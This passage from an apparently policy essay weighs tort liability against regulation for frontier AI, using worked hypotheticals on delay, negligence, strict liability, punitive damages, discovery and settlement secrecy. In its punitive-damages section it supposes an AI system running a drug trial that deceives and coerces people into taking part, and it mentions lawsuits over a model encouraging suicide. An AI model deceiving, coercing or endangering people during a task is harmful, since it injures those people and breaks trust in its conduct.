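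Liability's cost advantage over regulation is large for activities like driving, where regulators would have to inspect millions of people. It is much smaller for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them. Litigation is also expensive. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* puts lawyers' fees and overheads at 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on tort claims. Even if the true share were half that, a few dozen inspections a year could easily cost less than one large group of lawsuits.

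### Ten years of courts or a regulator

Shavell's model leaves out delay, which may matter as much as accuracy. In another hypothetical example, type A failures are again vivid and easy to trace, and type B failures are diffuse, but type B now causes 80 units of harm a year without precautions, compared with 20 for type A. Spending x on preventing one type divides its harm by 1 + x, and developers have 4 units a year to spend.

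Suppose court rulings lead developers to spend 85% of this budget on type A, the same as its share of opinions in the earlier example. A regulator that cannot tell which type matters more splits the budget evenly.

| | Spent on type A | Spent on type B | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Best split | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Courts | 3.4 | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| Regulator | 2 | 2 | 33.3 |

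If rulings begin to guide developers after two years, total harm over ten years is 2 × 100 + 8 × 54.5, or about 636. If the regulator's rules take effect after t years, the total is 100t + 33.3(10 − t), which is below 636 only when t is less than about 4.5. A regulator that knew nothing about the two types could therefore take four years, twice as long as the courts, and still reduce total harm by more.

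Using both courts and a regulator would be better than waiting for the regulator alone. If the regulator needs five years, relying on it alone would allow harm of 667, slightly more than relying on the courts alone. If courts guided developers from the second year until the regulator took over in the fifth, total harm would be 530.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the comparison:

- If only half of the skew affected developers' spending, so that 55% went to type A, courts would leave yearly harm of 34.8. The regulator would then have to act within about 2.2 years.
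- If type A caused 80 units of harm and type B caused 20, courts would leave 30.7 a year and beat the regulator even if both acted at once.
- If the regulator reacted to a famous failure by putting everything into type A, harm would be 84 a year, far worse than under the courts.

Several kinds of evidence could replace the invented numbers. To estimate how much harm each type of failure does, researchers could review a random sample of AI logs and trace what happened to the people involved, as doctors did with hospital charts. Developers could measure what precautions achieve by testing models with and without them. The most important measurement here is how closely safety spending follows court rulings, since a type of failure that accounts for 85% of opinions may not account for 85% of spending. Nobody seems to have measured this, but researchers could start by comparing companies' safety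 budgets before and after a major ruling.

The delays are easier to estimate. *Garcia* settled after 15 months with no ruling on care, and the *Benavides* verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that courts are too slow for AI and that their delay is already affecting outcomes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. California's law on frontier developers took effect about a year after it was introduced, though it demands much less. If courts needed six years to guide developers, the regulator in the example would have a little over seven years.

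### Whether tort law should lead

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a useful but secondary role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Tort law develops only as fast as suitable cases reach judgment, and most viable claims settle first. It is also poorly suited to harms such as election interference, which do not injure any particular person.

One argument for regulation is that liability's effect on a company depends on what the company believes about its own product. The developer that most underestimates its model's dangers will be the most eager to release it, so the threat of a lawsuit has the least effect where it is most needed. A rule requiring every developer to run the same tests applies however safe a developer believes its model to be.

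Even so, they would keep tort law alongside regulation. Companies may find it harder to lobby dozens of state courts than one agency. Complying with the rules is also rarely a complete defence to a tort claim, so a developer has reason to do more than the rules require.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks as courts, but earlier and with less information. No known set of rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so a regulator can require only established precautions. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes will look for better ones. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) also argues that liability does not require politicians to agree on how dangerous AI is, because a company that is sure its model is harmless should expect to pay very little.

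Weil contrasts AI with climate change. A tax suits carbon emissions because we can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide but cannot trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He expects AI's risks to be hard to measure in advance, but he thinks victims will mostly be able to trace harms to a particular system. This assumption about tracing is the weakest point in his case. If most of the damage comes from diffuse failures that nobody traces, AI resembles carbon emissions more than he allows, and by his own reasoning liability is the wrong main tool for those failures.

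### Strict liability or negligence

Weil favors strict liability partly because he expects courts in negligence cases to examine too little of a defendant's conduct. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil predicts that courts will likewise ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

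The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill based on a similar view. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, on the grounds that the law has always treated such risks as abnormally dangerous.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. But courts have ruled in so few AI suits that this is only weak evidence of how they would respond.

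His main objection to strict liability is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker, but it can also help thousands of companies repair their systems, and the developer earns only a small part of what those repairs are worth. If the developer had to pay for every attack, it might withhold a model that did more good than harm. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009), which examines whether regulation can usefully supplement litigation, likewise assumes that society gains more than the firm from the firm's activity. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting developers impose risks on other people.

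As a middle way, Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, a jury should be free to infer that the developer was careless without expert evidence. This would lower the cost of suing, so lawyers could afford to take smaller claims and courts would see a wider range of failures. It might also give developers less guidance, because the jury would not have to identify the precaution the developer failed to take.

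### Doubts about courts

Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early for liability to be the main tool. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set rules for a technology whose safety practices are still forming. He also fears that small companies could not keep up with different rules in fifty states, and he wants Congress to prevent such differences. Weil replies that strict liability sets no rules for developers to follow, so it can vary between states without creating fifty sets of requirements.

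The R Street Institute comes closest to arguing that litigated cases are unrepresentative. It describes regulation by litigation as "selection bias producing fragmentary, delayed signals". It complains both that speculative suits will burden developers and that arbitration clauses and limits on class actions keep many injured people out of court. Both could be true, in which case lawsuits would be a very poor sample of AI failures. But the second complaint is also an argument for making it easier to sue. R Street would prefer that industry groups write standards and courts enforce them, but those groups may also have a biased view of failures.

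Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes competing private certifiers that the government would authorise and oversee. A developer that chose to be certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. Ball doubts that a single government agency could adopt new technology quickly enough or find the money to do the job well.

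A certifier could inspect a company before anything went wrong, which courts cannot do. But the legal protection for certified developers would keep many misuse cases out of court, so the standard for preventing misuse would depend almost entirely on what certifiers noticed. Developers could also choose an undemanding certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers, but nobody has tried them on AI.

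Ball worries less than Weil about losing the deterrent effect of lawsuits. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argues that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

Much of this debate is about facts. Weil and Ramakrishnan make different predictions about negligence trials, and a few rulings on whether a developer should have released a model at all would show who was right. Weil and Ball disagree about how companies respond to very large, unlikely losses. Frazier doubts that judges can assess AI developers' precautions, while van der Merwe and colleagues think expert evidence can partly make up for judges' lack of expertise. The evidence on selection bears most directly on how much AI harm victims can trace, which determines how well any form of liability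 can work.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a careful developer releases a model that saves many businesses from cyberattacks but helps a criminal ruin one. Strict liability makes the developer pay, while negligence leaves the loss with the victim. Weil thinks whoever creates a risk should bear it, even if the activity benefits others. Ramakrishnan would sometimes deny the victim compensation to preserve those benefits. But he thinks it may be wrong to burden a plaintiff who almost certainly has a good claim just because her investigation would inform the public.

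R Street treats legal uncertainty as a loss of liberty in itself, because developers cannot know in advance what the law requires. Someone injured while legislators wait for better evidence might reasonably see the delay as a greater injustice than the uncertainty.

None of these writers wants judges to work out the standard alone. Weil, who gives tort law the largest role, writes that his case "should not be mistaken for an argument for judge-made law". He wants legislatures to impose strict liability and compulsory insurance before cases reach court. Insurers would then have to judge how dangerous a model was before its release, though they too would have few past claims to learn from. Ramakrishnan, the main defender of negligence, concludes that frontier AI urgently needs regulation as well. The practical question is therefore how courts could do their part better.

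### Making near misses expensive

Weil's best-known proposal is to use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to charge developers for disasters that did not happen. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the hundred would therefore receive an extra $20 million.

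Awards of this size would bring in many cases that lawyers now turn down. They could also produce more rulings, because under the Landes-Posner-Gould condition a smaller disagreement is enough for a trial when more money is at stake. But someone must still suffer a compensable injury and trace it to the system, so the proposal would not bring failures that hurt nobody to court.

The arithmetic also holds only if a smaller failure was certain to happen and lead to a judgment. If the chance of that was one in ten, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. To correct this, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might be more than the developer owned. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such failures are rare, or if the precautions that prevent small harms do little to prevent catastrophes.

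Existing law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award Weil discusses is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would be harder to change.

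### Suits chosen by attorneys general

Attorneys general can sue where no injured person would, as California did over the Hugging Face break-in. Courts have written so few opinions on AI that a few such suits could greatly change the mix of failures they see. In the earlier example, courts wrote about 5 opinions on type A failures and 0.9 on type B. Four more opinions on type B would reduce type A's share from 85% to about half. If developers divided their spending in the same proportions, yearly harm in the ten-year example would fall from 54.5 to about 33, the same level as under the regulator.

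Two-thirds of suits may settle, so getting four court opinions could easily require a dozen suits. Attorneys general would also have to look for obscure failures even though voters care more about famous ones. Frazier doubts that their offices have the technical knowledge to oversee complex AI systems. A state could address both problems by giving a specialist unit the incident reports that developers already have to file and asking it to choose cases partly for what others could learn from them.

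### Opening companies' records

Discovery can bring a developer's near misses, and its response to them, before a court. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations directly helped start some car recalls. In the suits against OpenAI, several families allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If discovery supports this, the court will learn something about pre-release testing that applies far beyond chatbots and suicide.

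Tort liability may lead companies to investigate and record fewer risks, to avoid creating evidence for future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan considers this one of liability's worst effects, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

Legislation could discourage developers from staying ignorant of risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, and treating that work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages if a developer harms someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the risk or did not employ independent evaluators. These damages still depend on a successful lawsuit, so they would do least about hidden failures. A duty to keep records that officials could inspect at any time would not depend on a lawsuit.

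### Limiting secret settlements

R Street objects that confidentiality agreements often hide useful information. Some states already restrict these agreements. Florida, for example, has refused since 1990 to enforce agreements that conceal public hazards. A broader rule could require parties to publish the alleged failure and any promised safety changes, while keeping the victim's name private.

Publicity would also change which cases settle. In the earlier example, a developer that stood to lose three times the damages would pay up to $5.65 million to settle a strong claim, and the plaintiff would accept $2.15 million. If a public settlement attracted other claims that cost the developer more than the $3.5 million difference, the developer would no longer offer the plaintiff enough to settle, and the strong claim would go to trial. Courts would then see more careless defendants and could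 say more about what counts as too little care.

Injured people would bear the burden of this improvement. Some would face a trial they did not want, and others would lose the extra money companies now pay for silence. A less burdensome version would let the parties keep the sum secret but not the facts about the product. Neither version would reveal failures that nobody sued over, so secrecy rules address only the later and probably smaller part of the selection problem.

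### Letting legislatures set the duty

A statute could let legislators or an agency set the safety standard instead of courts. They might require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and secure their weights, and courts would decide whether a defendant had complied. The standard could then cover failures that had not yet come before a court.

Whether regulation avoids the problem of unrepresentative cases depends largely on how specific the statute is. R Street objects that the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would hold developers to open-ended standards. If a law requires only "reasonable" safeguards, judges will still have to define "reasonable" from the same unrepresentative cases. A law that lists particular tests may soon be out of date. As a compromise, the statute could name the hazards a developer must address, and an agency could update the tests.

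Some legislators would protect developers from lawsuits if they met a safety standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could stop safety practices from improving, because a company that had met the standard would have little reason to do more. Courts would also have fewer chances to discover that the standard was inadequate. If compliance counted as evidence of care but didn't settle the case, courts could still notice what the legislature had missed.

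A good standard still has to be enforced. If only injured people can sue over a breach, developers will have the strongest reason to obey the parts of the statute that prevent visible injuries. They could neglect duties about diffuse harms at little risk, however clearly the legislature had written them. Enforcing those duties requires an inspector, or a government lawyer who can sue without waiting for a victim.
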